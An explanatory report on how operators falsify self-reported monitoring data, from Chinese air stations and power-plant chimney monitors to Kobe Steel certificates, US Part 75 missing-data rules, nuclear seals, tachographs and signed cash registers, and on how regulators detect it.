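Federal rules accept a quarter's data from an air-quality monitor, even one that should run every day, if it has delivered at least 75% of its scheduled readings. This leaves room for breakdowns, but also for deliberate shutdowns. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, looked for such shutdowns by comparing missing readings with local air-quality alerts, which officials issue from forecasts before the monitor can record the bad air they expect.

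Researchers first examined a monitor in Jersey City that had stopped during the 2013 "Bridgegate" traffic jam, which officials caused by closing lanes to the George Washington Bridge. The monitor's sampling rate fell by 33% on alert days. The researchers then tested more than 1,300 monitors across the country and found clusters with a similar pattern in 14 metropolitan areas.

At the usual 5% threshold, a test of 1,300 monitors that nobody had tampered with would flag about 65 by chance, so the researchers used methods designed for many simultaneous tests. Hot weather could also explain the pattern, since it raises pollution and may cause equipment to fail. The result is a good reason to inspect particular monitors, but it is weaker evidence of why any one of them stopped.

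### Kobe Steel's inspection certificates

Kobe Steel, a large Japanese metals maker, falsified results on the inspection certificates supplied with its metal, which listed properties such as strength and dimensions. In October 2017 it admitted that staff had rewritten results that missed customers' specifications and had sometimes entered results for tests that nobody had done. In a March 2018 report, the company traced the practice back to the 1970s at some plants and counted about 600 affected customers, including makers of cars, aircraft and trains.

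Kobe Steel uncovered the scheme through an internal review of its businesses' quality records, which it ordered after false data surfaced in 2016 at a group company that made spring wire. Managers learned of the wider falsification in August 2017, and the company disclosed it publicly about six weeks later. Its chief executive resigned, and in 2019 a Japanese court fined the company 100 million yen, then about $900,000.

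Kobe Steel's customers who checked the metal mostly found it safe, probably because many had set stricter specifications than they needed. That margin may help explain how the falsification lasted so long, since the parts didn't fail and staff could tell themselves that a small shortfall did no harm. Kobe Steel responded by automating more of its testing and recording, so that staff handled fewer results manually.

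Operators can also automate falsification. In 2021 Mitsubishi Electric admitted that one of its plants had falsified inspections of train air conditioners since about 1985, partly with a computer program that generated the results.

### Coal samples in China's carbon market

China's national carbon market opened in July 2021 and at first covered only power plants. A plant must surrender one allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide it emits. It usually calculates its emissions from data on the coal it burns, including the coal's carbon content. Plants could test for carbon content or use a default value of 0.03356 tonnes of carbon per gigajoule of heat, which the ministry had set high to encourage testing.

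The high default also made a false test valuable. A plant that moved from the default to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's standard figure for ordinary bituminous coal, 0.0258, would cut its declared emissions by 23%. At an allowance price of 50 yuan, that cut was worth about 11.5 million yuan to a plant that had been declaring 1 million tonnes. The rules then in force capped the fine for false reporting at 30,000 yuan, the price of 600 allowances, so the fine alone could not have deterred such a plant even if detection were certain.

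In March 2022, the Ministry of Ecology and Environment published a notice naming four firms that served such plants, after its inspection teams had checked emissions reports in late 2021. The ministry accused one consultancy of altering test reports and directing the preparation of false coal samples, and a laboratory of issuing unreliable results. It also criticised two verification firms for superficial or defective checks. The problems ran from sampling to verification, so a verifier comparing a plant's report with its laboratory certificate could have found that they matched.

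The government has since lowered the default carbon content to 0.03085, which reduces the saving in the example from 23% to 16%. It also requires plants to upload key data every month, which leaves them less time to fabricate consistent records. Since May 2024, State Council regulations have set the fine for false reporting at five to ten times the illegal gain, or 500,000 to 2 million yuan if the gain is below 500,000. A firm can also no longer both prepare and check emissions reports in the same province.

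### Traces that false data leave

Invented readings are often too smooth. Suppose an instrument's random errors have a standard deviation of 5%. An honest reading then falls within 1% of the true value about 16% of the time, and ten in a row do so about once in 100 million sets of ten. Someone who copies last week's figure with small changes will easily produce such a run. But a program can add realistic scatter to invented readings, and an honest record may look smooth because the instrument reports averages.

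Invented figures can also have the wrong first digits. In many collections of numbers that span several orders of magnitude, about 30% begin with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9, a pattern called Benford's law. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, applied it to the Toxic Release Inventory. For lead and nitric acid, plants' reported figures did not follow the law, although concentrations measured by government monitors did. The monitors also did not always show the large drops in emissions that plants reported. Plants may estimate their releases, and rounding can distort first digits without any dishonesty, so the disagreement with the monitors is the stronger evidence.

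Missing readings can be as informative as false ones if someone knows how often to expect them. Suppose telemetry shows no flow at a sewage works on 2% of days, but samplers find no flow on two of ten visits. Chance would produce at least two such visits about 1.6% of the time. That would justify a closer look, but not an accusation. The same is true of readings that bunch just under a legal limit.

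Falsifying readings is harder when there is a second source, because the falsifier has to make both records agree. A second source is most useful when the operator doesn't control it. Zou used satellite data, and the Environment Agency had evidence from contaminated oysters. Southern Water's telemetry and tanker records helped to identify its staged events, but the company held those records itself, so they were of little use to outsiders until Ofwat demanded documents.

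Falsified readings are also easier to detect if the thing measured still exists. A customer can cut a piece from a Kobe Steel beam and test it years later, but nobody can resample sewage that has gone out to sea or coal that a plant has burnt. A retained coal sample is no use as a check if the plant swapped it.

### England's decision to end self-monitoring

In July 2025 the Independent Water Commission, which the UK government had appointed to review the industry, recommended "significant reform" of operator self-monitoring, according to a summary by the law firm Slaughter and May. The environment department, Defra, went further and promised to end self-monitoring. Water UK supported this, saying that the public had no faith in the scheme, whatever its efficiencies.

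On 20 January, the day the UK government published its white paper *A new vision for water* (2026), ministers promised to replace self-monitoring with "open monitoring", which would give the public data in near real time (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Asked whether there was an end date for self-monitoring, a junior environment minister repeated the commitment and said that the new approach would rely on more digitisation and automation (Hardy, 2026, *Water*). In another answer, *Water Companies*, she said that the Environment Agency had supplied initial cost information and that a full assessment would follow.

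Water UK says that Environment Agency inspections more than doubled in 2025, and The Independent's *Water companies to undergo ‘MOTs’* reported in January 2026 that the agency was carrying out 10,000 in the year. Some are unannounced, which should make it harder for operators to prepare a site.

Live public data would make it much easier to notice that a works stops flowing on sampling days. It would do less about a monitor like the one at Eastchurch, whose range was too short to show compliance, because the public would only receive the misleading reading sooner. To address that problem, the House of Commons environment committee (EFRA) called on 4 November 2026 for robust third-party verification of the companies' data, as well as full public access to it (*Water sector reform must close loopholes on pollution reporting*). The committee opposed larger fines, having heard evidence that they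 leave companies with less money to prevent pollution. It preferred a credible threat to put failing companies into special administration, a temporary regime that can lead to new owners.

In *Reforming the water sector* (2026), the EFRA Committee asked for the new regulatory framework to be in place by 2030. The government had not yet introduced its Water Bill when the committee reported. In a press release from the same month, *Communities to get a stronger say over billions of pounds*, Defra said the government's reforms include criminal liability for water bosses who hide sewage spills.

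## Did automatic monitoring make pollution reports more truthful?

England's plan for live data from sewage works is based on the assumption that figures are harder to falsify when staff don't handle them before they reach the regulator. China made this change to its city air monitors between 2012 and 2014. Cities switched at different times, so economists could measure how much the reported figures changed when local officials could no longer edit them.

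### Chinese cities before and after the switch

China's central government judges city leaders partly on air quality. Before monitoring became automatic, the cities' own environmental bureaus collected the readings and sent them to the central government, which did not validate them. A bureau could leave out the worst hours or days, or report a lower number.

Outsiders already had reason to doubt China's official air-quality figures. In *Effortless Perfection*, Ghanem and Zhang (2013) found suspicious jumps at the cut-off for an official "blue-sky day" in the figures of about half of Chinese cities. Their data covered PM10, airborne particles up to 10 micrometres across, from 2001 to 2010. In 2008 the US embassy in Beijing began to tweet hourly readings of finer particles, and these readings were typically higher than the official figures suggested.

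Under the new system, stations sent their readings to the central government in real time, and official websites updated them every hour. Software raised an alert when a station's readings differed from those of nearby stations. A daily PM10 average now needed at least 20 hours of readings, up from 12. Most of the money went on instruments for pollutants that the cities had not measured before. The PM10 instruments and method stayed the same, so new equipment can't explain a jump in PM10 readings.

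Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, looked for a jump in reported pollution at 654 stations in 123 cities when each city switched to automatic monitoring. They used a regression discontinuity design, which compares readings just before and just after a sharp cut-off, here the day of the switch. Actual pollution should not change abruptly on that day, so a sudden change in the figures suggests that officials had been reporting them differently. Each station supplies its own comparison, but all the stations in a city switched together, so the study rests on 123 switches, not 654 independent ones.

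Reported PM10 rose immediately by about 35 micrograms per cubic metre after the switch to automatic monitoring, and the increase lasted. The study's headline figure of 35% is the rise as a share of the average after the switch. The rise is about 41% of the average before the switch, which was about 85 micrograms.

The fuller working paper, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2019), tests several innocent explanations for the jump. Neither satellite measurements of haze nor readings from US consulates in five Chinese cities show a jump on the switch dates. The weather didn't change abruptly on those dates, and the stricter rule on hours of data does not explain the jump by itself. Some cities switched before their deadline and might have picked a favourable moment, but the jump was larger, at 57 micrograms, in the 84 cities that switched on the deadline.

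Other details fit tampering. PM10 determined a city's official pollution index more than 90% of the time, so officials had little reason to falsify anything else. After automation, reported nitrogen dioxide rose by only 6%, and sulphur dioxide showed no clear change. Day-to-day variation in PM10 rose by about 42%, so some of the earlier figures may have been too smooth to be genuine. At one station in the city of Zhuzhou, reported PM10 rose several-fold from around 11 micrograms per cubic metre, a level implausibly clean for an industrial city. Readings at stations in Beijing and Beihai hardly changed.

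### How large and how widespread was the under-reporting?

Greenstone and colleagues also estimated the jump in reported pollution separately for 74 cities with enough data around the switch. The jump was positive in more than 70% of the cities and statistically significant in 33 cities. If no city had falsified its data, chance would produce about two significant increases. The estimate exceeded 75 micrograms in 12 cities. Poorer cities and cities with dirtier air tended to have larger jumps, while a measure of corruption convictions did not predict them on its own.

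The journal's summary, the American Economic Association's *Automating air pollution monitoring* (2022), gives the increase as 28.2 micrograms, or roughly 30%. This probably differs from the 35% figure because it averages the estimates for the 74 cities, while the 35% pools readings from all the stations. Pooling gives more weight to cities with many stations and includes cities whose data had gaps. When the working paper gives more weight to cities with more precise estimates, the average is only 17 micrograms. All of these measures show under-reporting, but the typical city probably under-reported by less than the headline figure suggests.

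Garnache, Ghosh and Gibney (2024), in *Replication*, reran the analysis and reproduced the results. The findings held up when they rebuilt the weather data in several ways and changed the statistical controls. With alternative weather data, one subsample showed a jump in the satellite measurements, but it was too small to matter and did not appear in the full sample, so they concluded that it did not invalidate the original findings.

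After the switch to automatic monitoring, online searches for anti-haze face masks tripled, and searches for air filters rose by 28%. Searches predicted sales fairly well where the researchers had data on both. This may mean that people had bought too little protection because they believed the false figures. However, mask searches started from almost nothing, and the government publicised air pollution at the same time as it automated the monitors. Greenstone and colleagues accept that they cannot separate the effect of automation from that of the publicity.

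### Automatic monitors in power-plant chimneys

Factories and power stations measure their own emissions with continuous emissions monitoring systems (CEMS), instruments fixed in chimneys that record pollutant levels around the clock. From the end of 2013, 14,410 Chinese firms had to upload their hourly readings to public websites.

Karplus, Zhang and Almond (2018), in *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China*, compared readings from the plants' own monitors with satellite data for 256 coal plants in four provinces. In July 2014 the limit on sulphur dioxide in chimney gas fell from 400 to 200 milligrams per cubic metre in most places, and to 50 in heavily polluted, populous "key regions". The monitor readings fell by an average of 13.9% after the new limits took effect.

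A satellite can't separate one chimney's emissions from those of others nearby, so the comparison used only 35 plants that each made up at least half of the power capacity within 35 kilometres. Reported sulphur dioxide fell more at these plants than across all 256.

| Isolated plants | Fall reported by chimney monitors | Fall seen by satellite |
|---|---|---|
| All 35 | 37% | 18% |
| Limit of 200 | 33% | 21% |
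| Limit of 50 (key regions) | 51% | none |

The satellite decline was about half the reported one, but that alone is not a sign of cheating, because the satellite also picks up other sources in the area, which dilute the effect of a plant's cut. In regions with the looser limit, the plants made up on average 82% of nearby power capacity. If they also produced 82% of the sulphur dioxide, a 33% cut would lower the area's total by about 27%, not far from the 21% the satellite showed. When Karplus and colleagues kept only plants with at least 70% of local capacity, the two figures matched at about 27%.

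Dilution explains the results in the key regions much less well. The plants there had a similar share of capacity, so a 51% cut should have lowered the area's total by about 41%, but the satellite data showed no fall. Still, only 190 of the 901 monthly observations came from these regions, and the satellite estimate has a margin of error of roughly plus or minus 20 percentage points. A real cut could have gone undetected, though it would probably have been much smaller than the one the plants reported.

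There are other innocent or half-innocent explanations. CEMS data give the concentration of sulphur dioxide in the gas, not the total amount, so a plant that ran harder could report a lower concentration and emit as much as before. A plant could also shift production to boilers that had no monitor. In that case every reading would be true, as with the householder who never mentions her second meter. Nearby factories might have polluted more, but Karplus and colleagues found no such increase in those factories' own monitoring data. (That check relies on the same sort of self-reported figures.)

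Gaps in the data are another possible sign of tampering. Some plants had gaps averaging 19 days, which they blamed on faulty emission controls. In key regions, reported compliance improved substantially afterward. Managers may have adjusted the monitors while they were off, or engineers may simply have repaired the controls. The penalties did little to discourage tampering, because fines for false data had historically been lower than fines for exceeding the emission limit.

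The best evidence against widespread fabrication is that the plants reported many violations. In key regions, the share of hours in which they reported meeting the limit fell from 100% to around 50% after the deadline. Managers who could freely invent readings would presumably have reported compliance. Karplus and colleagues conclude that manipulation was far from universal but may have grown where compliance was costly or difficult.

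Karplus said in MIT's *Checking China's pollution by satellite* that governments "can and should" use remote sensing as an independent check. It is of limited use for checking single plants, since only 16% of the plants in the study were isolated from other plants, even by the looser definition. Regulators also have to check how a satellite product was made, because some of the most detailed maps of particle pollution combine satellite images with readings from ground monitors. Falsified readings would partly distort the maps used to check them.

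### Who still controlled the instrument

The two studies don't contradict each other. Greenstone and colleagues measured what happened when cities could no longer control the record. Karplus and colleagues had no data from before the chimney monitors were installed, so they could assess whether the automatic readings were believable but not whether they were better than the manual ones they replaced.

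The city officials and power companies suspected of falsifying data also had different opportunities to do so. After the switch, city officials could no longer change readings on their way from the station to Beijing, and neighbouring stations and foreign consulates could measure the same air. A power company kept the instrument on its own site, in a chimney whose gas nobody else sampled. Its staff could reach the sampling tube, the analyser's settings and the computer that sent out the data.

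Cities had lost control of the record, but their bureaus still ran and maintained the stations until 2016, and some tampered with the air reaching the sensors instead. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) describes spraying water near the sensors as a common tactic. In Xi'an, officials stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers, and sometimes took it out when the readings looked too low. In 2017 a court there sentenced seven people to between 15 and 22 months in prison.

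The ministry responded by taking the stations away from the cities. It divided the country into 12 lots and awarded two each to six private firms by tender. The ministry paid the firms itself, and their contracts covered cities in several provinces, which should have made it harder for them to form local ties. Physical tampering continued. In the coal city of Linfen, people working for the environmental bureau interfered with six national stations more than 100 times between April 2017 and March 2018, and a court sentenced the bureau's former head to two years in prison.

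Fisman and colleagues argue that cities also found a way to influence their monitoring firms. A city could still hire its firm for other work, such as running extra stations in industrial zones. Among pairs of cities and firms that did some business between 2015 and 2018, the chance of signing such a contract in a given quarter rose by 16.6 percentage points after the reform, compared with an average of 12.5% in 2015. After a city signed a contract, the stations' reported particle levels and air-quality index fell by 3% to 5%, while satellite estimates did not change.

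The contracts were not randomly assigned, and a city that hired the firm may also have cleaned the streets around its stations, which a satellite average over 10 kilometres would not show. However, two other results support the suspicion of collusion. Contracts rose mainly where the city's party secretary was 57 or younger and so still eligible for promotion. After the contracts, cities penalised polluters near the stations less often, relative to those farther away, and cleaner streets alone would not obviously explain this change.

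China has since made falsification riskier for polluters. Since January 2017, the courts have treated a major polluter that falsifies its automatic readings while discharging certain pollutants, including sulphur dioxide, as guilty of the crime of polluting the environment. National regulations on environmental monitoring, in force since 1 January 2026, also make polluters responsible for the truth and accuracy of their data and forbid tampering with it. Karplus and colleagues' data end in mid-2016, before these changes, so their findings may not describe how plants behave now.

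### The American rules for chimney monitors

US coal plants also keep their monitors on their own sites, but the rules give them less opportunity to falsify readings. Under the acid rain programme that Congress created in 1990, a power plant must surrender one allowance for every ton of sulphur dioxide it emits. The monitoring rules are in 40 CFR Part 75.

Each day the plant tests the monitor with gas of known concentration, at a low and a high level. If the reading is too far off, the monitor's data do not count until it passes again. Once or twice a year, a testing team measures the chimney gas with separate equipment, using an EPA reference method, while the monitor is running. If the monitor reads low on average, the plant must scale up its later readings. It may not scale them down if the monitor reads high.

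The rules also penalize missing data. For every hour without a valid reading, the plant must report a substitute value, which becomes less favorable to the plant as the monitor's availability falls. Availability is the share of the last 8,760 operating hours, about a year of continuous running, that have valid data. The plant must recalculate it for each hour of a gap, according to FindLaw's *Determination of monitor data availability for standard missing data procedures*.

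When monitor availability is at least 95%, the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) allows a plant to fill a gap of up to 24 hours with the average of the hours before and after it. For a longer gap, the plant must use at least the 90th percentile of its last 720 valid hours, the level that only a tenth of those hours exceeded. The minimum for long gaps rises to the 95th percentile when availability is between 90% and 95%, and to the highest reading of the 720 hours when it is between 80% and 90%. Below 80%, the plant must report the maximum potential concentration, roughly the most that its fuel could produce.

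Suppose a plant without a scrubber (equipment that removes sulphur dioxide from the exhaust) runs non-stop and emits 1 ton an hour. In its last 720 valid hours, the 90th percentile of its hourly emissions was 1.1 tons, the 95th was 1.2 and the highest was 1.5. The most it could emit is 4 tons an hour. Its monitor has a perfect record until the manager switches it off for 100 days, or 2,400 hours.

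| Availability | Hours of the outage | Tons charged per hour | Total tons charged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | 1–438 | 1.1 | 482 |
| 90% to 95% | 439–876 | 1.2 | 526 |
| 80% to 90% | 877–1,752 | 1.5 | 1,314 |
| Below 80% | 1,753–2,400 | 4.0 | 2,592 |

The plant must surrender allowances for about 4,914 tons, more than twice the 2,400 it emitted. The monitor's availability also stays low for months after it is back on, so the plant must surrender more allowances for any genuine breakdown in that period too. The regulator doesn't have to prove why the monitor stopped. By contrast, the US air-quality monitors that need only 75% of their scheduled readings can miss the rest without penalty.

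These tiers still leave some temptation to cheat, because the early substitutes are based on the plant's past emissions. If the manager burned dirtier coal during the outage and the plant emitted 2 tons an hour, it would emit 3,504 tons in the first 73 days and pay for only about 2,322. The gap could be far larger at a plant with a scrubber, since the manager could turn off the scrubber and the monitor together.

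Part 75 sets an extra condition for such plants. The part reproduced in J. J. Keller's *Units with add-on emission controls* refers to operating data showing that the controls were "operating properly" during the missing hours. Without that evidence, the plant generally has to report the maximum potential concentration from the first missing hour. An operator might also falsify the scrubber's records, but those records would have to match the scrubber's use of limestone and electricity. The rules also require the monitor to run whenever the plant burns fuel, except during maintenance, testing and breakdowns, so deliberately shutting it down is itself a violation.

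Costly substitute values discourage only gaps in the data. Calibration and reference tests are meant to catch a monitor that reports a false but plausible number every hour. But the plant does the daily calibration itself, knows when the reference test will happen, and usually hires the firm that does it. An outsider can make a cruder check from a plant's coal purchases, because each ton of sulphur burned produces about two tons of sulphur dioxide. If a plant without a scrubber reports much less sulphur dioxide than its purchases imply, either the readings or the fuel records are wrong.

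## How well have seals and tamper-evident meters held up?

The American rules for chimney monitors rely on frequent tests and on making gaps in the data expensive. Some regulators also seal the instrument, or have it digitally sign its data, so that interference leaves a trace. Nuclear inspectors, road police, tax offices and electricity companies have tried this, with mixed results.

### What an intact seal proves

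Suppose an inspector measures the contents of a container and fixes a numbered seal to the lid. If she finds the same seal undamaged a year later, she can conclude that nobody has opened the container, provided that the seal is genuine, that opening the container would have marked it, and that she would have noticed the mark. Johnston (2006) explained to utility companies in *New Research on Tamper-Indicting Seals* that a seal, unlike a lock, is meant only to record that someone got in.

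An intact seal is not evidence about anything outside the container. If the owner moved half the stock to an undeclared building before the first visit, the inspector will find the seals intact on every later visit and will need another way to look for the missing half.

Inspectors rarely check every seal and can miss damage on the ones they do check. Suppose a site has 200 sealed containers, and an inspector examines 40 at random and recognises interference half the time. If the operator has opened one container, the inspector has a 10% chance of finding out (0.2 × 0.5). If the operator has opened ten, her chance is about two in three. Training her to recognise every opened seal would raise these chances to 20% and about 90%. Examining 80 seals without the training would achieve roughly the same but take twice as long.

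### How easily experts defeat seals

Roger Johnston's team at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the US tried to get past 94 seals without leaving a trace an inspector would find. *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*, by Johnston and Garcia, reports that the team defeated all 94 with quick, cheap, low-tech methods, and that a seal's price was a poor guide to its security.

The team later extended the work to 244 seals, from simple mechanical designs to high-tech electronic ones. The most expensive cost 10,000 times as much as the cheapest. According to Argonne National Laboratory's *Defeating Existing Tamper-Indicating Seals*, more than half were used in critical applications and about 19% had a role in nuclear safeguards. For each seal, the researchers measured how long a well-practised person working alone needed to defeat it with low-tech methods.

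These tests show what a skilled attacker can do, but give little evidence of how often anyone does it. The researchers could practise on spare seals for as long as they liked, whereas a thief may have only a few minutes beside a parked lorry. A regulated firm has more opportunity than the thief because it keeps the sealed instrument on its own premises for months and may be able to buy the same type of seal to practise on. A firm that kept AI chips in the sealed enclosures some researchers propose would have the same advantages.

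*New Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, Warner and colleagues, 2006) traces the weakness to the need for ordinary seals to store evidence of tampering until an inspector arrives, which gives the attacker time to hide the evidence or fit a counterfeit. The paper proposes "anti-evidence" seals, which start with a secret that only the seal's owner knows and erase it when someone interferes. An inspector then asks for the secret, which an attacker who has opened the container can't provide. In the terms used earlier, such a seal is tamper-responding.

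Johnston concluded that a cheap seal with good inspection can outperform an expensive one with poor inspection. Inspectors need to know how a particular seal is likely to fail and what to look for, and someone has to keep track of unused seals and destroy old ones. Los Alamos National Laboratory offered to help train seal users, and noted that a security programme does not fail just because someone can defeat one of its seals. *Assessing the Vulnerability of Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2005) draws on 13 years of vulnerability assessments covering hundreds of seals and cargo security programmes. Much of this evidence comes from a single team.

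### Nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. Operators measure their own material and states report the figures, so the system begins with self-reported measurements. Inspectors then check whether the accounts balance:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

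Suppose a fuel plant starts the year with 1,000 kg of uranium, receives 400 kg, ships 395 kg and ends with 1,003 kg. That leaves 1,000 + 400 − 395 − 1,003 = 2 kg unaccounted for, and inspectors ask whether ordinary measurement error could explain it. Seals reduce the amount they must measure again. If 600 kg is in containers with intact seals, inspectors can reuse the earlier measurement for that material and concentrate on the other 403 kg.

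Inspectors also put seals on reactor components and cameras in spent-fuel stores, according to a tutorial by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear risks. They compare each facility's design with what the state has declared, to check that nobody has altered the facility for another purpose.

The IAEA supplies the seals and keeps what it needs to check them. Inspectors remove its traditional metal seals and send them to Vienna, where staff compare the marks inside with photographs taken before the seals were issued. The agency's cameras and electronic seals sign their data with secret keys that it controls. When inspectors rely on the operator's own instrument, they look for ways to authenticate its signal so that the operator's staff can't alter the data on the way.

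How often the IAEA inspects nuclear material depends on how quickly someone could turn it into a bomb. The agency aims to detect a diversion within a month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for spent fuel and a year for natural or low-enriched uranium. In 2021, its inspectors verified about 27,900 seals, roughly 100 for each of the 275 or so inspectors it regularly deploys. It also had 1,563 cameras at nuclear facilities and monitored 137 facilities remotely, according to IAEA figures shown at a student conference that year.

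There is no group of similar states without safeguards to compare against, so nobody can measure the effect of these seals as economists measured the effect of automatic air monitors. The evidence consists of individual cases. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq ran a secret uranium-enrichment programme, partly at Tuwaitha, where inspectors regularly verified its declared material and found no reason for alarm in its accounts.

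In response, the IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors access to more places. Energy Jobline's *IAEA Applied Safeguards for 190 States* (2025) reports that, for 2024, the IAEA could conclude that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 of the 137 states with both the protocol and a comprehensive safeguards agreement. For another 61, it could conclude only that declared material remained in peaceful use, because it was still assessing whether there was any undeclared material or activity. Confirming that sealed material is still there is much easier than showing that there is no other material, so the narrower conclusion doesn't mean those 61 states are under suspicion.

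Tamper evidence is of little use without enforcement. In December 2002, North Korea removed the International Atomic Energy Agency's seals and disabled its cameras at the Yongbyon nuclear site, then expelled its inspectors. The agency knew almost at once, but North Korea still went on to test a nuclear weapon in 2006.

When inspectors lose track of nuclear material, they have to find and measure it again, because even an unbroken earlier record doesn't establish where the material went afterwards. Iran has blocked the monitoring agreed in its 2015 nuclear deal since February 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program*. The IAEA later reinstalled some cameras under a new agreement with Iran (Asharq Al-Awsat, *IAEA Affirms Reinstalling Surveillance Cameras in Iran*), but these can't show what happened while the old ones were off. The IAEA (2025) reported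 that inspections stopped completely after attacks on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and that by November inspectors had returned to many undamaged facilities, though Iran had not restored full access.

### Lorry tachographs

EU rules limit how long lorry and coach drivers may drive without rest. A tachograph in the cab records driving and rest times, and a sensor on the gearbox detects when the vehicle moves. Hauliers have a strong motive to falsify these records because staff account for 30% to 40% of their operating costs.

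The original tachograph recorded on a waxed paper disc. Vehicles registered since May 2006 have had a digital tachograph, which encrypts the data and stores it in the device and on the driver's smart card. Those registered since 15 June 2019 have had a smart tachograph, which also records the vehicle's position by satellite. A European Commission staff paper explains that a second version adds border crossings and the place of loading and unloading. Heavy lorries on international routes had to have this version by August 2025, and some vans by 1 July 2026, according to Business Motoring's *Logistics UK warns van operators ahead of tachograph deadline* (2026).

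Approved workshops install the tachograph, seal its sensor and check the installation at least every two years. National authorities, certified by a European one, issue the cryptographic keys, so hauliers don't hold the keys that sign their records. But hauliers have daily access to the vehicle, and they choose and pay the workshop.

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment on measures enhancing the effectiveness and efficiency of the tachograph* (2011) called the digital tachograph "tamper-proof", then described products on sale for interfering with its sensor signal. European police bodies estimated that such interference made up about 30% of tachograph offences and misuse of driver cards about 40%. Some drivers falsely reported a card lost to get a second, and others borrowed a colleague's card, so the device recorded their driving accurately but attributed it to the wrong person.

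The seals were often poor. The EU had set no minimum standard for them, and forgeries were available online. Some operators put seals on parts that didn't need them, to avoid fines from officers who didn't know the rules. The encryption had also become outdated, because the rules had no procedure for replacing methods that had become too weak.

Some workshops were dishonest or careless. When national authorities chose workshops for the digital system, they excluded an estimated 30% for a history of fraud, but police still distrusted some of the rest. They were particularly concerned about hauliers that owned the workshop calibrating their lorries. Ordinary audits rarely exposed this kind of fraud. Dutch inspectors had more success by stopping vehicles at random just after calibration and having the work repeated. Independently repeating an auditor's measurement in this way, to test the auditor,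 is called a back-check.

In 2007 and 2008, police across the EU found about 300,000 offences involving recording equipment in nine million roadside checks, or about 3%. British officers found fraud or manipulation in 10% to 20% of their checks. Britain made most of its checks with 258 officers, compared with 3,500 in France and 5,937 in Germany. A study that the Commission cites attributes the British officers' success to better training and equipment. They may also have been more likely to stop suspicious vehicles, so the difference is weak evidence of how honest British hauliers were.

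The later figures don't show a clear improvement from better devices. The table draws on the European Commission's report on the *implementation in 2021-2022 of Regulation (EC) No 561/2006* (2024). Equipment offences include faults and misuse as well as manipulation. Their rate per 1,000 days is calculated from the other figures.

| Checks in the EU | 2019–2020 | 2021–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Roadside vehicles with a digital tachograph | 74% | 83% |
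| Drivers' working days checked | 108.9 million | 111.7 million |
| All offences found | 2.25 million | 3.03 million |
| Share involving recording equipment | 9% | 12% |
| Equipment offences per 1,000 days checked | 1.9 | 3.3 |
| Officers trained to analyse digital records | 20,058 | 17,081 |
| Devices for analysing the records | 13,031 | 8,336 |

Equipment offences found per day checked rose by about three-quarters, even though more vehicles carried the better device. More cheating could explain the rise, but so could better selection of vehicles and firms to inspect. Inspectors also moved more of their work from the roadside to company offices, where they find more offences per day checked. The decline in analysis devices would have made manipulation harder to find, so the true rate may have risen more. Earlier figures are no clearer. A European Parliament summary of an older Commission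 report puts the share of equipment offences at 11%, up from 10%.

Police can now read some data by radio from the smart tachograph in a moving lorry, so they can stop only the lorries that look suspicious. Bulgaria has seven antennas for this. On two days in February and March 2026, its inspectors examined 108 vehicles and found 27 offences, 15 of them involving tachographs or drivers' hours (Darik News' *Контрол на пътя* (2026)). They chose many of these vehicles because of a warning signal, so the results can't show how common cheating is. Greek traffic police in Thessaloniki found 12 drivers using someone else's card in the first quarter of 2026, but only one electronic manipulation device, according to Autotypos' *Σε ποια περιοχή της Ελλάδας είχαμε 807 παραβάσεις από φορτηγά* (2026). Borrowing a card may be easier than using a device, or it may be easier for police to detect.

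### Signed cash registers

A shopkeeper who wants to hide sales from the tax office can leave a sale out of the register or delete it afterwards. Signed registers are designed to expose deletion. In Sweden, a certified control unit connected to the register stores and signs each transaction, and the tax authority reads its data directly, according to the trade site Fiscal Requirements.

Austria has gone further since 2017 by linking each receipt to the previous one. The register computes a short fingerprint of receipt 41 and includes it in the data that the signing device signs for receipt 42. If the shopkeeper later deletes or alters receipt 41, receipt 42 no longer matches, and he can't produce a new valid signature without the device. A customer's copy of receipt 41 would also be evidence of the change. The chain doesn't reveal sales he never entered or deletions of the most recent receipts.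 To detect those deletions, an inspector needs a customer's receipt or a copy that had already left the shop.

Sweden made certified registers compulsory in 2010, and economists could measure the effect because firms reported their registers to the tax office in different months. The Swedish Tax Agency's *Requirement of cash registers* (2013) found that reported turnover rose by an average of 5.2% the month after a firm reported its register, with a margin of error of 1.2 points. The rise was 4.1% for restaurants, 3.3% for hairdressers and 9.5% for other services. Food shops showed no clear change.

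The agency judged that at least 1% would last, worth about 3 billion kronor a year in tax, but it based this on a visual reading of the data. Engström, Hagen and colleagues later published a fuller analysis, *Effects of electronic cash registers on reported revenue* (2025). According to Jönköping University's summary of their study, *Cash register law crashed* (2024), reported turnover rose by about 4% at first but returned to its old level within a few months. This makes the lasting gain doubtful, although the two results are not independent, because Engström also did the statistical work for the agency.

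The researchers suspect the effect faded because businesses found other ways to hide income. The agency suggested it may also have faded because firms newly paying tax on all their sales raised prices and lost customers. In late 2012 its inspectors visited 901 randomly chosen companies with certified registers, counted customers or made purchases, and compared these with the register. About 12% of companies had not registered every purchase, and 8.7% of all purchases were missing. The evaluation includes no similar survey from before 2010, so it can't show whether unregistered purchases had become less common.

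Inspections were also too rare at first. In 2010 the agency made more than 50,000 supervisory visits, mostly to check that firms had a proper register, but only 3,100 visits to check whether they used it for every sale. The rules covered about 74,000 companies, so the average chance of a visit to check use was around 4% a year. By 2012 the agency had raised it to 16%. The fee for a first offence was then 10,000 kronor, so even if every visit caught a cheating firm, the expected fee was 1,600 kronor a year. Hiding 100,000 kronor of sales saved about 20,000 in VAT alone, although a full audit could recover the tax and add surcharges.

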